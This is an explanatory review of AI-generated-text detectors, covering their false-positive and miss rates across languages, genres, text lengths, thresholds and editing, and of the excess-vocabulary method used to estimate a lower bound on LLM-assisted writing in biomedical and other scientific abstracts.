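Some studies from the same year found false-positive rates from zero to 100%, with the largest differences between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available, non-commercial detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an academic editing company where Jeong works. Four detectors that use simple statistics of token probabilities flagged between 99.8% and 100% of these human texts. Binoculars, which adjusts perplexity for context, flagged 0.0%. Three others flagged less than 1%, and the remaining five flagged between 17% and 93%.

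Park and colleagues tested each manuscript before and after a native-speaking editor had corrected it. The four simplest detectors flagged at least 99.9% of the corrected versions too, which suggests that non-native English doesn't explain their near-total failure. Their default thresholds were evidently useless for academic prose in general. Among the detectors with intermediate flag rates, the same editing had opposite effects. It lowered the rate from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE, a trained classifier, and raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on token probabilities. Scores generally shifted more when the editor had changed more. Hiring a human editor can therefore make an author more or less suspect, depending on which detector the journal uses.

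Free detectors can be good, as Binoculars shows, but some of the best-known ones are very old. One that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output is still in use. Versions of it flagged 95% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's study at a threshold of 0.5, and 93% of the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study. Pangram's low error rates don't help a student who is accused because of such a tool.

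Language can matter as much as the choice of detector. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) collected 3,811 Kazakh passages written by people before ChatGPT, from encyclopedias, news, other websites, and student reports and essays. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai did not list Kazakh as a supported language, so Ozaman tested five free detectors that a Kazakh school could download, all trained on English. One, TMR, flagged 81.4% of the human test passages but only 52% to 64% of the machine-written ones, so its flag was, if anything, evidence of human authorship. Another flagged 59.3% of the human passages, and a third, Fakespot, flagged 25.5%.

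The fifth detector, HC3, flagged no human passages, but it flagged no machine-written passages either. A false-positive rate is of little use without the matching detection rate, including the near-zero rates in Park and colleagues' study.

Many of the web passages in Ozaman's data were broken, badly translated or otherwise poor examples of human Kazakh. In a fresh sample of 52 human passages, Ozaman judged only 33 to be valid. But TMR flagged 28 of those 33 as AI-written, so defective passages do not explain its errors.

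Genre also affects how often human writing is flagged. The detector that flagged 59.3% of the Kazakh passages overall flagged 48.3% of the encyclopedia entries and 79.6% of the student essays and reports, which are the texts a school would use it on. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction. A 2023 study by Dalalah and Dalalah, which *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* discusses, found more false flags in literature reviews than in other parts of academic papers, presumably because literature reviews tend to be formulaic.

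Detectors usually make more errors on short texts, but whether false positives rise or fall depends on the detector. When Ozaman cut the Kazakh passages to their first 50 words, Fakespot's false-positive rate rose to 87.6%, while TMR's fell to 14.2%. A neural classifier that Ozaman trained on Kazakh flagged 7.6% of full human passages and 24.4% of the 50-word versions, apparently because it had learned to treat brevity as a sign of AI. In its training data, 18.5% of the machine texts had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. Commercial detectors showed a much smaller effect in English. On passages of under 50 words, the highest false-positive rates Jabarian and Imas found were 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews.

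A detector that separates human from AI text well can still flag many human texts if its threshold is too low. Ozaman's classifier ranked texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it flagged 7.6% of human passages. Resetting the threshold using other human text from before ChatGPT cut the false-positive rate on 50-word passages from 24.4% to 1.0%. However, the recalibrated classifier missed more AI text, catching only 47% of the text from one Kazakh-built model and 63% from another. Setting a threshold accurately also requires a lot of suitable human text. Ozaman had 391 passages, and calculates that a threshold set on so few to give a 1% false-positive rate could actually give a rate between 0.4% and 2.6%.

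Changing a detector's threshold does not help if its scores don't distinguish machine-written text from human writing. When Ozaman reset the thresholds of the five English-trained detectors to allow false flags on 1% of human-written texts, none of them caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written text, which is about what flagging texts at random would catch.

### Accusing a person on the strength of a score

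The case for using the best detectors is stronger than it was in 2023. In several independent tests on ordinary English prose of a few hundred words, Pangram's false-positive rate was about 0.1% or lower and GPTZero's was 1% or lower, counting only the "AI" label as a flag. Where AI use is common, a text flagged this way is very likely to be AI-written.

Without detectors, people often rely on their own suspicion, which is much less accurate. In the admissions study, five members of the admissions staff judged how likely 100 essays were to be AI-written. Their AUROC was 0.70, using GPTZero's labels as the standard. They also gave lower quality ratings to the essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged them. A university that bans detectors does not protect its students from false suspicion, because teachers can still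 suspect students who use words like "delve".

Relying on a detector's average false-positive rate to accuse an individual has two problems. First, the chance of a false flag grows with repeated checks. If a student submits 40 pieces of work during a degree, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is about 4%. With a 1% rate, it is 33%. Second, the average can hide a group for whom the detector works badly. If 2% of writers had a style that drew false flags 5% of the time, and nobody else was ever falsely flagged, the average would still be 0.1%.

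Little is known about whether such groups exist for current detectors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points to anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. The admissions essays are somewhat reassuring about non-native speakers, but they don't show how detectors treat autistic applicants' writing, and they were written by people competing for places on a graduate program.

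Published work may be another special case if, like the Declaration of Independence, it is in the models' training data. Janelle Shane, a science blogger, tested a passage from her own 2019 book in late 2022, and a detector rated it machine-written with 98.7% confidence, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). The best current detectors seem to handle such text better. Half of Jabarian and Imas's human passages came from novels on Project Gutenberg, a free online library that model developers could easily have used for training, and Pangram flagged none of those passages at a threshold of 0.5.

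The most serious objection is that an AI detector, even one with a very low error rate, gives the accused person nothing specific to answer. A plagiarism checker shows the source that a student copied, so anyone can compare the two texts, but an AI detector has no source to show. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* accepts the evidence of high accuracy but disputes that a score can establish where a text came from regardless of context.

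Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, told NPR that a prospective client ran her writing sample through several detectors and told her they had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it all herself, but outsiders can't check this and she couldn't prove it to the client. Agreement among several detectors is weaker evidence than it looks, as the 18 unanimously flagged TOEFL essays show. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to try to look more human.

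The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens after a text is flagged. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide what rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then adjust the detector's threshold to meet it. They recommend a strict cap in education. At a cap of 0.5%, Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text in their collection. They also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their 1,992 human-written passages are too few to verify it, since a single false flag would be a rate of 0.05%. A university could be reasonably sure of a rate below 0.1% only if the detector flagged none of about 3,000 essays that its own students wrote before ChatGPT.

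The evidence supports treating a flag from a well-tested detector as a reason to look at drafts and talk to the author, but not as proof of misconduct. An editor choosing among hundreds of stories has less at stake in each decision. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, does not screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," Clarke told NPR. A rejection without an accusation can still harm the writer. McGraw's client says the decision was based on experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags.

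## When AI-assisted writing goes unflagged

A university that demands a very low false-positive rate must set a high threshold, so its detector will miss more AI-assisted work. The detector is also more likely to miss a text that scores lower, for example because it is short or because the AI left most of the author's words in place.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 human-written essays and 1,000 AI-assisted ones:

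| Score | Human-written essays | AI-assisted essays |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 950 | 100 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 150 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 9 | 200 |
| Above 0.9 | 1 | 550 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags 50 human-written essays and misses 100 AI-assisted ones, so its false-positive rate is 5% and its false-negative rate is 10%. If the university raises the threshold to 0.7 to protect more innocent students, the false-positive rate falls to 1% but the false-negative rate rises to 25%. At 0.9, the rates are 0.1% and 45%.

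Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 spares 40 human authors from being wrongly flagged but lets through 150 more AI-assisted essays. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 spares only nine more authors and lets through another 200 AI-assisted essays. As the threshold rises, the lack of a flag also becomes weaker evidence that a person wrote the essay. About 10% of unflagged essays are AI-assisted at 0.5, compared with 31% at 0.9.

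*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) measured this trade-off on mathematical papers. Its detector reads an image of the page, because extracting text from a PDF garbles the formulas. The detector's thresholds were set on about 350,000 human-written passages, enough to measure very small false-positive rates. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those passages, it caught 92% of proofs written by five leading language models. It caught 82% at a false-positive rate of 0.01% and about 67% at 0.001%, so reducing false positives by a factor of 100 raised the share of missed proofs from 8% to about 33%.

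Raising a detector's threshold adds far fewer misses when few human and AI texts have similar scores. When Jabarian and Imas raised Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, its miss rate on text from GPT-4.1 rose only from 0.5% to 1.6%. OriginalityAI's miss rate on text from Claude Opus 4 rose from 30% to 42%.

A detector's default setting can be stricter than its user needs. When Huang and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on text extracted from PDFs, its own labels identified 32% of the AI-written proofs. It caught 66% after they reset the threshold to allow a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the original threshold accounted for about half of the misses. The true false-positive rate is uncertain, because they set the new threshold using only 3,000 human passages, and 0.1% of those is three passages.

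Counting "Mixed" labels as flags works much like lowering the threshold. It cut Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6% in an Epoch AI test where models imitated particular authors. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that it also made Pangram's false-positive rate much higher.

### Light editing

A likelihood method averages over every token in a text, including those an edit left unchanged. Suppose human text in some genre has an average log perplexity of 3.0 and AI text 2.4. If a chatbot replaces a tenth of the tokens in a human draft with more predictable ones, the average falls only to about 2.94, so the unchanged tokens almost hide the edit. They also dilute the signal in stylometric averages, such as the share of function words.

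Some neural detectors give lightly edited text a low score by design. EditLens is trained to predict how much a model has changed a text. Its training labels are based on the distance between the embeddings of the original and edited versions, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. According to Huang and colleagues, a distance below 0.03 gets the label 0, the same as untouched human text, and a distance above 0.15 gets the label 1. The label rises evenly in between, so a distance of 0.09 gets 0.5. Pangram uses EditLens technology in its version 3 detectors. The developers therefore intend a text with corrected commas to score low, although this counts as a miss under the broad definition of AI-assisted writing.

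*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, from August 2026, reports how often Pangram and GPTZero flag edited abstracts. The researchers collected 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 of them from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, produce three new versions of each. In the lightest condition, the model rewrote the abstract without seeing the article. In the next, it rewrote the abstract with the full article available, and in the heaviest it wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The table gives the share of these versions that each detector missed at a threshold of 0.5:

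| Task given to the model | Pangram, 2013–2015 | Pangram, 2023–2025 | GPTZero, 2013–2015 | GPTZero, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the abstract | 36% | 20% | 62% | 51% |
| Rewrite it using the article | 20% | 18% | 55% | 49% |
| Write a new abstract from the article | 3% | 3% | 16% | 15% |

In the lightest condition, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector had flagged any of the older abstracts before the model edited them, so the edits must have caused the flags on those abstracts.

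The rates for recent abstracts are probably higher because some of them had already received AI help. Pangram flagged 15% of the recent abstracts before the experiment edited them. If all of those stayed flagged after editing, and Pangram flagged 64% of the rest, the total would be about 70%. The remaining 10 percentage points could come from earlier AI help that Pangram had missed, or from changes in how researchers write.

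A lower threshold would also have caught many of the edits that Pangram missed in older abstracts. Pangram ranked edited versions above originals almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, but a quarter of the edited versions scored about 0.14 or less, below the threshold of 0.5. The originals averaged 0.002.

### Two readings of the same flag

Catching more of those edits would be an improvement only if AI editing counts as AI writing. After the lightest edit, Pangram flagged 197 of the 306 older abstracts. It missed the other 109 if editing counts, but it wrongly flagged the 197 if an abstract polished by a chatbot still counts as the human author's writing.

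Moving the threshold cannot improve the results under both readings, because each flag is correct under one and wrong under the other. GPTZero flagged only 115 of these abstracts, so it is the worse detector under the first reading and the better one under the second.

The second reading is less damning because the edits were not very light. The prompt asked Gemini to rewrite the abstract "to sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes, but set no upper limit. The researchers acknowledge that this is closer to light generative rewriting than to correcting grammar. A journal that allows only proofreading might well want such a text flagged.

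Detectors seem to flag text less often when the AI is asked to make only small changes. NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, limited AI use in one category of papers to copy-editing and similar minor changes, and tested whether Pangram would leave such edits unflagged. The organisers had GPT-5.5 edit ten passages of about 100 words from papers published in 2022. Pangram flagged none of them after proofreading or light copy-editing. Ten passages are too few to show that such flags are rare, since a detector that flagged a quarter of copy-edited texts would still flag none out of ten about 6% of the time.

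AI polishing is harder to detect in mathematics than in prose, presumably because formulas leave a model less wording to change. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of their detector with a separate label for AI-polished text. At a false-positive rate of 0.005%, it classed 69% of polished proofs as human-written, compared with 29% of polished prose passages.

### Short texts and mixed authorship

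A short text gives a detector fewer tokens to average over, so a few unusual word choices can pull an AI text's score into the human range. NeurIPS tested this by running Pangram on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT. Pangram divides a document into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and flags each window with an AI probability above 0.75. At the normal window size, it flagged all the text in the ten papers. It flagged 91% on average with windows of about 100 words, and only 62% with windows of about 50 words.

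Jabarian and Imas found far fewer misses. Pangram missed almost no AI passages of under 50 words, except some news passages from two of the four models. Miss rates on short reviews were low partly because, for each genre, they chose the threshold that best separated the human and AI passages in their own collection. Pangram's threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 0.0077 for Amazon reviews.

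Pangram gave short AI texts lower scores than long ones. The gap between its average scores for AI and human text was 1.00 for novels but 0.80 to 0.89 for restaurant reviews. Human reviews scored so close to zero that a very low threshold could still separate the two groups, but a teacher who uses a threshold of 0.5 or 0.75 would miss more short AI texts.

When a person and a model each write part of a document, the signal can be strong in one passage and absent from the rest. A single score for the whole document dilutes that signal, just as unchanged words dilute the signal of a light edit. Scoring windows of text separately helps only if the AI-written part fills enough of a window. NeurIPS also cut short the ten human passages from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 complete them. Pangram never flagged a passage in which the model had written 20% or less.

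NeurIPS accepted that 100-word windows would miss more AI text because it wanted to avoid penalising papers that contained only a little. As a result, only seven of the ten ChatGPT papers had at least 90% of their windows flagged, the level at which the conference rejected a paper without further evidence.

### Models and styles missing from the training data

A new model may not produce the cues that a classifier learned from its training examples. In an extreme case from Jabarian and Imas's study, the free detector trained on GPT-2's output had an AUROC below 0.5 on news articles for all four newer models, so it tended to rate the human articles as more machine-like than the AI ones.

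Huang and colleagues measured the effect by leaving each of four models in turn out of the training data and then testing the detector on it. The share of proofs caught was 11 percentage points lower for unseen models when the detector read LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians typeset papers. The image-based detector's rate fell by 7 points. LaTeX offers several ways to mark the start of a formula, and models differ in which they use most often. The researchers suspect that the first detector had partly learned these differences, which don't show on the printed page.

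Commercial detectors currently seem to be good at detecting text that new models write from ordinary prompts. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 texts, including research abstracts, that the researchers generated with recent models. Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro simple requests such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Of the 297 resulting passages, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two. Regular retraining probably helps. Pangram says its May 2026 release is better at detecting the latest models.

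The style of the output mattered more in Epoch AI's test. When the same three models imitated a particular author, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. When the models wrote in a scientific style, the detectors missed 24% to 29%. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages, though it had caught all the text Gemini wrote from plain prompts. The detectors had evidently learned to recognise the models' usual style better than other styles the models can adopt.

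Detectors can also miss AI text in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the AI texts in one non-English collection, while a free detector caught only 36%.

### Later rewriting

Detectors analyze only the final text, so editing can remove cues that a model left in an earlier draft. Some authors do this by hand, for example by deleting words such as "delve". In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged at most 4% of AI-written abstracts that had been put through a commercial rewriting tool. Jabarian and Imas, using a different tool, found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer passages and missed only slightly more of the shorter ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres.

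The choice of threshold cannot explain why Pangram did so much worse on the abstracts. At least three-quarters of the rewritten abstracts had a Pangram score of 0.000, so even the tiny thresholds that Jabarian and Imas used for reviews would have missed them. Genre and length are also unlikely to be the main reason, because Pangram caught 97% of the newly generated abstracts before the tool changed them.

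The most plausible explanation is that the studies used different rewriting tools and different versions of Pangram. A classifier may have learned to recognise one tool's output but not another's. Each study tested only one tool, so neither result gives a general miss rate for rewritten text. Pangram also lists better detection of rewritten text among the improvements in its May 2026 release, which came after the version used on the abstracts.

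The abstract experiment reveals an awkward incentive. An author who only has a chatbot polish an abstract is far more likely to be flagged than one who has a chatbot write the whole abstract and then disguises it. The researchers warn against combining the two results into a single accuracy figure, because the first counts the polished text as human and the second counts the rewritten text as AI. But a university that allows polishing and bans ghostwriting would have to tell the two apart, and these detectors' scores do not show which took place.

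## How marker words give a minimum estimate for a whole collection

A detector's flags are hard to turn into an estimate of AI use across a whole collection, because nobody knows what share of real AI-assisted abstracts the detector misses. Counting marker words avoids this problem but gives only a minimum estimate.

The idea comes from epidemiology. During the Covid pandemic, researchers compared total deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The excess measured the pandemic's toll without establishing the cause of each death. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reasoning to words. It compared the vocabulary of 2024 with a prediction from earlier years, so it needed no reference text from a language model and no guesses about the prompts scientists use.

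### From 15 million abstracts to 379 words

Kobak and colleagues analysed 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Many contained stray text, such as a copyright line or instructions for citing the article. These lines often start appearing in a journal in a particular year, which would make the word "copyright" seem suddenly popular. The researchers used more than 100 search patterns to remove the stray text.

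They then built a table with a row for each abstract and a column for each of 273,112 words. A cell contains 1 if the abstract uses the word at least once and 0 if it doesn't. A word's document frequency for a given year is the share of that year's abstracts that use it. Different forms of a word, such as "mask" and "masks", have separate columns.

The baseline for 2024 comes from the two years before chatbots could have had much effect:

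expected 2024 frequency = 2022 frequency + 2 × (rise from 2021 to 2022, or zero if the word fell)

If a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.5% in 2022, the formula gives 5.5% for 2024. If it fell from 5.0% to 4.5% over those years, the formula gives 4.5%, although a straight line would give 3.5%. This is deliberately cautious, because a higher baseline leaves a smaller gap. The researchers left out 2023 because some authors were already using chatbots by then.

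They compared each word's observed frequency with its baseline using the frequency gap (observed minus baseline) and the frequency ratio (observed divided by baseline). A rise from 0.1% to 1% of abstracts gives a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.2 but a gap of 10 points. In 2024, "delves" had a ratio of 28.0, "underscores" 13.8 and "showcasing" 10.7. Some plainer words had large gaps, including "potential" (5.2 points), "findings" (4.1) and "crucial" (3.7).

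A word counted as an excess word if its gap was above one percentage point or its ratio was above a cut-off, which was higher for rarer words. In 2024, 454 words qualified. Some could have spread because scientists had started studying new things, so the researchers separated content words, such as "masks" and "convolutional", from style words, such as "intricate" and "notably", which could appear in a paper on almost any subject. They reviewed all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 by hand, in alphabetical order and without seeing each word's year, and left any they could not place unlabelled.

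This left 379 style words for 2024, of which 66% were verbs and 14% adjectives. Only these words served as markers of AI use.

### Combining words into sets

The gap for "potential" suggests that chatbots were used on at least 5.2% of the year's abstracts. Most other words, including the best-known ones, give much lower figures. The first preprint of the study, from June 2024, put the minimum at 10%. The linguist Mark Liberman questioned this figure the following month in Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* All forms of "delve" appeared in only 0.59% of PubMed's 2024 entries, so even if ChatGPT had written all of those entries, the total would be far below 10%.

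The 10% figure did not depend on "delve", although Liberman's arithmetic is right. The minimum depends on the gap between a word's observed and expected frequency, but people notice words with a high ratio of the two. A rare word can become 17 times more common while its frequency rises by only about half a percentage point.

Adding up the gaps for several words would not give a valid minimum. The gaps for "potential", "findings" and "crucial" add up to 13 points, but that total counts an abstract three times if a chatbot put all three words into it. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted each abstract once if it contained at least one word from a set. The baseline for the set is the share of abstracts that would have contained at least one of those words if nobody had used chatbots.

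A larger set of words detects more AI-assisted abstracts, but it also includes more abstracts that would have contained one of the words anyway. To balance these effects, the researchers tried sets containing every style word below a given frequency. The gap was largest when they included every style word found in fewer than 2% of abstracts. This rare set has 291 words and a gap of 13.6 percentage points.

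They also picked ten common words by hand to make the gap as large as possible: "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within". This set has a gap of 13.4 points. Averaging the gaps from the two sets gives the published estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this is at least 200,000 papers.

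Because the sets have no words in common, the researchers treat them as independent estimates. The two estimates agree, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a few odd words. However, both sets use the same abstracts and baseline years, so a general change in scientific style unrelated to AI could inflate both gaps.

### Why the gap is a minimum

Let p_LLM be the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a marker word. With prevalence β and baseline p_human, the mixture equation for the word's observed frequency q is

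q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

Subtracting p_human from both sides gives

q − p_human = β × (p_LLM − p_human)

The left side is the frequency gap. On the right, p_LLM is at most 1 and p_human is at least 0, so the difference in brackets cannot exceed 1. The gap therefore cannot exceed β. The same proof works for a set of words if "contains the word" becomes "contains at least one word from the set".

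The gap can be far below β. For example, if half of 1,000 abstracts are AI-assisted, and a word appears in 10% of the human abstracts and 40% of the AI-assisted ones, it appears in 50 human abstracts and 200 AI-assisted ones. That makes q 25% and the gap 15 points, less than a third of the true 50%. The gap misses 350 AI-assisted abstracts, 300 of which don't contain the word. The other 50 do, but about 50 of the 500 AI-assisted abstracts would have contained it without a chatbot.

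The proof does not require authors who use chatbots to be like those who don't. This matters because non-native English speakers may have more reason to use chatbots, and might also have used words like "invaluable" less often beforehand. Suppose that, without AI, the marker word would have appeared in 5% of chatbot users' abstracts and 15% of other authors' abstracts, which still averages 10%. With chatbots, q becomes 27.5% and the gap 17.5 points, still well below 50%.

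A marker word used as a detector has a false-positive rate of p_human and a detection rate of p_LLM. Dividing the gap by the difference between these rates would give β, but old abstracts can be used to estimate only p_human. Using the gap itself as the estimate amounts to assuming a detection rate of 100% and no false positives. No word is that accurate, so the true share must be higher.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, report that "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. The word can't reliably identify individual AI-written abstracts, because it would also flag a third of human-written ones. But the 17-point gap gives a higher minimum estimate of AI use than all 291 rare words gave for 2024, though for a later date and a different collection of papers.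 They also derive a tighter minimum by dividing the gap by 1 − p_human, where p_human is the word's expected frequency in human-written abstracts.

How much the gap underestimates AI use depends on what authors ask chatbots to do. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applied the method to nearly 400,000 Korean abstracts and also had several models write or edit abstracts. The marker verb *sisahada* ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in about 5% of real abstracts in 2019. When a 2026 OpenAI model wrote abstracts of normal length from their titles, 27% contained the verb. When the same model only polished 100 real abstracts from 2019, the number containing it rose from 9 to 11.

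This word's gap would be about 22 points if every author had a chatbot draft the abstract but about two points if they only had it polish the abstract, even though β would be 100% in both cases. The samples are small, but they suggest that light editing adds very little to a minimum estimate based on this word.

### When the figure can be too high

The algebra is certain, but the minimum also requires two things to be true of the collection. The baseline must be correct, and the excess must come only from authors' direct use of language models. Lee therefore calls the result a "conditional lower bound". The invented cases below all use a baseline of 10% and a word that appears in 40% of AI-assisted texts:

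| Invented case | True share β | Word's rate in unassisted texts | Observed rate q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 50% | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| The word was becoming fashionable anyway | 5% | 20% | 21% | 11 points |
| People copy the word from AI prose | 10% | 25% | 26.5% | 16.5 points |
| People avoid the word because it looks like AI | 50% | 4% | 22% | 12 points |

Fashion and copying put the supposed minimum above the true share. With fashion, the analyst's baseline is wrong because the word would have spread even if no one had used a chatbot. With copying, the baseline can be correct, but part of the excess comes from texts that no one used a model to write or edit. Avoidance only lowers the minimum, so the claim stays true but is less informative.

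Vocabulary changes without AI too. Liberman pointed out that "explore" had been gaining on "investigate" in PubMed for about 25 years, and that "delve" had been gaining on "explore" since 2009. The baseline allows for steady growth by extrapolating it, but the method gives a wrong estimate when growth speeds up just after the baseline years for a reason unrelated to AI.

Word frequencies can also change because the collection changes. If a database adds journals whose authors already use "crucial" more than most, the word becomes more frequent even though nobody writes differently. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, warns that a raw shift in vocabulary combines changes in how people write with changes in who is writing.

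Changes in formatting can also change how often a phrase appears. Lee found that a Korean phrase for "conclusion and suggestions" appeared at 33 times its expected frequency in a year before ChatGPT, because some journals had started dividing abstracts into labelled sections. Lee then removed such labels and kept only journals that had published at least five abstracts both in the baseline period and in the year under study.

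It is harder to rule out copying, because people may pick up a marker word from the AI-assisted papers they read, and word counts cannot separate their papers from those a model edited. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that language models have begun to influence spoken language. They accept that imitation raises the estimate, that avoidance lowers it, and that nobody knows which effect is stronger, but they believe both are smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing.

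Some evidence supports direct use of AI as the main cause. *Lexical Diffusion* compared ophthalmology articles from a single journal, some with a disclosure of AI writing assistance and some without. Those with a disclosure used more AI-associated terms in their discussion sections, but the study found no difference in ordinary academic terms chosen as a control. This ties the vocabulary to reported AI use, which a comparison of different years can't do. It does not show how much of the excess across science as a whole comes from imitation.

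Lee also found that a plain verb meaning "take a look at" had become much less common in the Korean abstracts. In 2026 it appeared in 7.3% of abstracts that contained a rising marker word and 12.7% of those that didn't. Authors who were picking up fashionable words one at a time would have little reason to drop their older ones in the same abstracts. A model that rewrites the whole text would change both at once, but as Lee acknowledges, so would an author who had adopted the whole style. The pattern therefore makes direct AI use more likely but doesn't prove it.

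### Testing the method on earlier years

A simple way to check the baseline is to run the same analysis on years when hardly anyone used a chatbot for writing. Any excess of style words in those years must have another cause. Kobak and colleagues analysed each year from 2013 to 2023 the same way as 2024.

Before the pandemic, large ratios were fairly common but large gaps were not. "Ebola" reached 9.9 times its expected frequency in 2015 and "zika" 40.4 times in 2017, but no word had a gap above one percentage point in any year from 2013 to 2019. Covid words then reached ratios above 1,000 and gaps of up to six percentage points. The number of excess words reached a pandemic peak of 190 in 2021 and then a higher total of 454 in 2024. If all forms of a word are counted as one, the figures are 180 and 343.

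Vocabulary changed very quickly during the pandemic without any help from AI, so a sudden jump is not enough to show AI use. But the excess words of the pandemic were almost all content words, such as "coronavirus", which suddenly appeared in thousands of papers because there was a new disease. The excess words of 2024 were almost all style words, such as "underscores" and "notably", and it is much harder to think of an event other than the arrival of chatbots that would make biomedical researchers in general start using them.

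Kobak and colleagues also measured the Covid literature with a set of four words ("covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars"). The gap for these words in 2021 was 6.9 points, about half the 13.5-point gap for AI style words in 2024. Nearly every paper about Covid contains at least one of the four words, and very few abstracts would have contained any of them without the pandemic, so the Covid gap is close to the true share of Covid papers. The gap for AI style words leaves out every AI-assisted abstract without a marker word. AI use in 2024 may therefore have been much more than twice as widespread as Covid research at its peak.

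Small gaps for single words do not guarantee a small gap for a set of 291, because many slight increases can add up. Lee tested both sets and single words on Korean abstracts from before ChatGPT, where the true share was practically zero. The sets gave false gaps of up to 2.9 points. Single words at least 1.5 times as common as expected gave false gaps of 0.1 to 2.2 points. Lee treats only an excess above these levels as meaningful.

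The error grows as the baseline is extrapolated further ahead. With a baseline fitted to two years and no minimum ratio, the largest false gap for a single word was 1.4 points one year ahead and 6.3 points four years ahead. Kobak and colleagues looked two years ahead. Lee also tried their formula on the Korean abstracts and found false gaps of at most 3.3 points at any distance. If PubMed's style words drifted by that much between 2022 and 2024, the 13.5% estimate would fall to about 10%. The comparison is rough because PubMed is far larger than Lee's collection and in another language.

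The choice of words can also introduce bias, because researchers who search thousands of words for the largest gaps will tend to pick some that rose by chance. Lee avoided this by using one half of the journals to choose the words and the other half to measure their gap. The resulting minimum was 7.8% for 2024, 20.6% for 2025 and 33.0% for the first eight months of 2026. Chance matters less in PubMed, which has more than a million abstracts for each year, but a word that rose for a reason unrelated to AI would still be more likely to be chosen.

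Another check is to count words that chatbots are not expected to overuse. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), Andrew Gray did this with "red", "blue" and "yellow" in the full texts of papers. He assumed that the number of papers containing at least one of these words would keep growing at the fastest yearly rate seen from 2017 to 2022. This gave an expected 1,426,478 papers for 2024, but the actual number was 1,460,370. The difference is 0.6% of that year's papers, so the method gives a small false excess even for colour words.

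Sanger and Maurer (2026) found the same abrupt change in another field. In *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, they analysed 149,452 abstracts published by the American Society of Civil Engineers. They fitted a line to each word's frequency from 2010 to 2022, then measured the gap between the line and the word's actual frequency in every year from 2005 to 2025. The 32 largest gaps were all in 2024 and 2025.

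Sanger and Maurer's overall estimates, 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025, are less cautious than the PubMed figure. They compared the share of abstracts containing words from their sets with the share in 2022, which assumes that, without chatbots, the words would have become no more common after 2022. But they note that many of the words had been growing more common for a decade. Their stricter test for individual abstracts, which requires at least four marker words, flagged 0.6% of abstracts from 2010 and 1.5% from 2022. Some of the increase after 2022 would probably have happened anyway, so their estimates are not safe minimums.

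### Misreading a minimum

A news release about the PubMed study, reproduced in Scimex's *AI Chatbots might be helping to write more than 1 in 10*, changed "at least 13.5%" to "as much as 13.5%", turning a minimum into a maximum. It also described the figure as the share of 2024 abstracts that included excess words favoured by language models. That share is much larger than 13.5%, which is the gap between the observed share and the share expected without language models. By Liberman's count, "potential" alone appeared in about 29% of PubMed entries in the first part of 2024, and most of those would have contained it without any chatbot.

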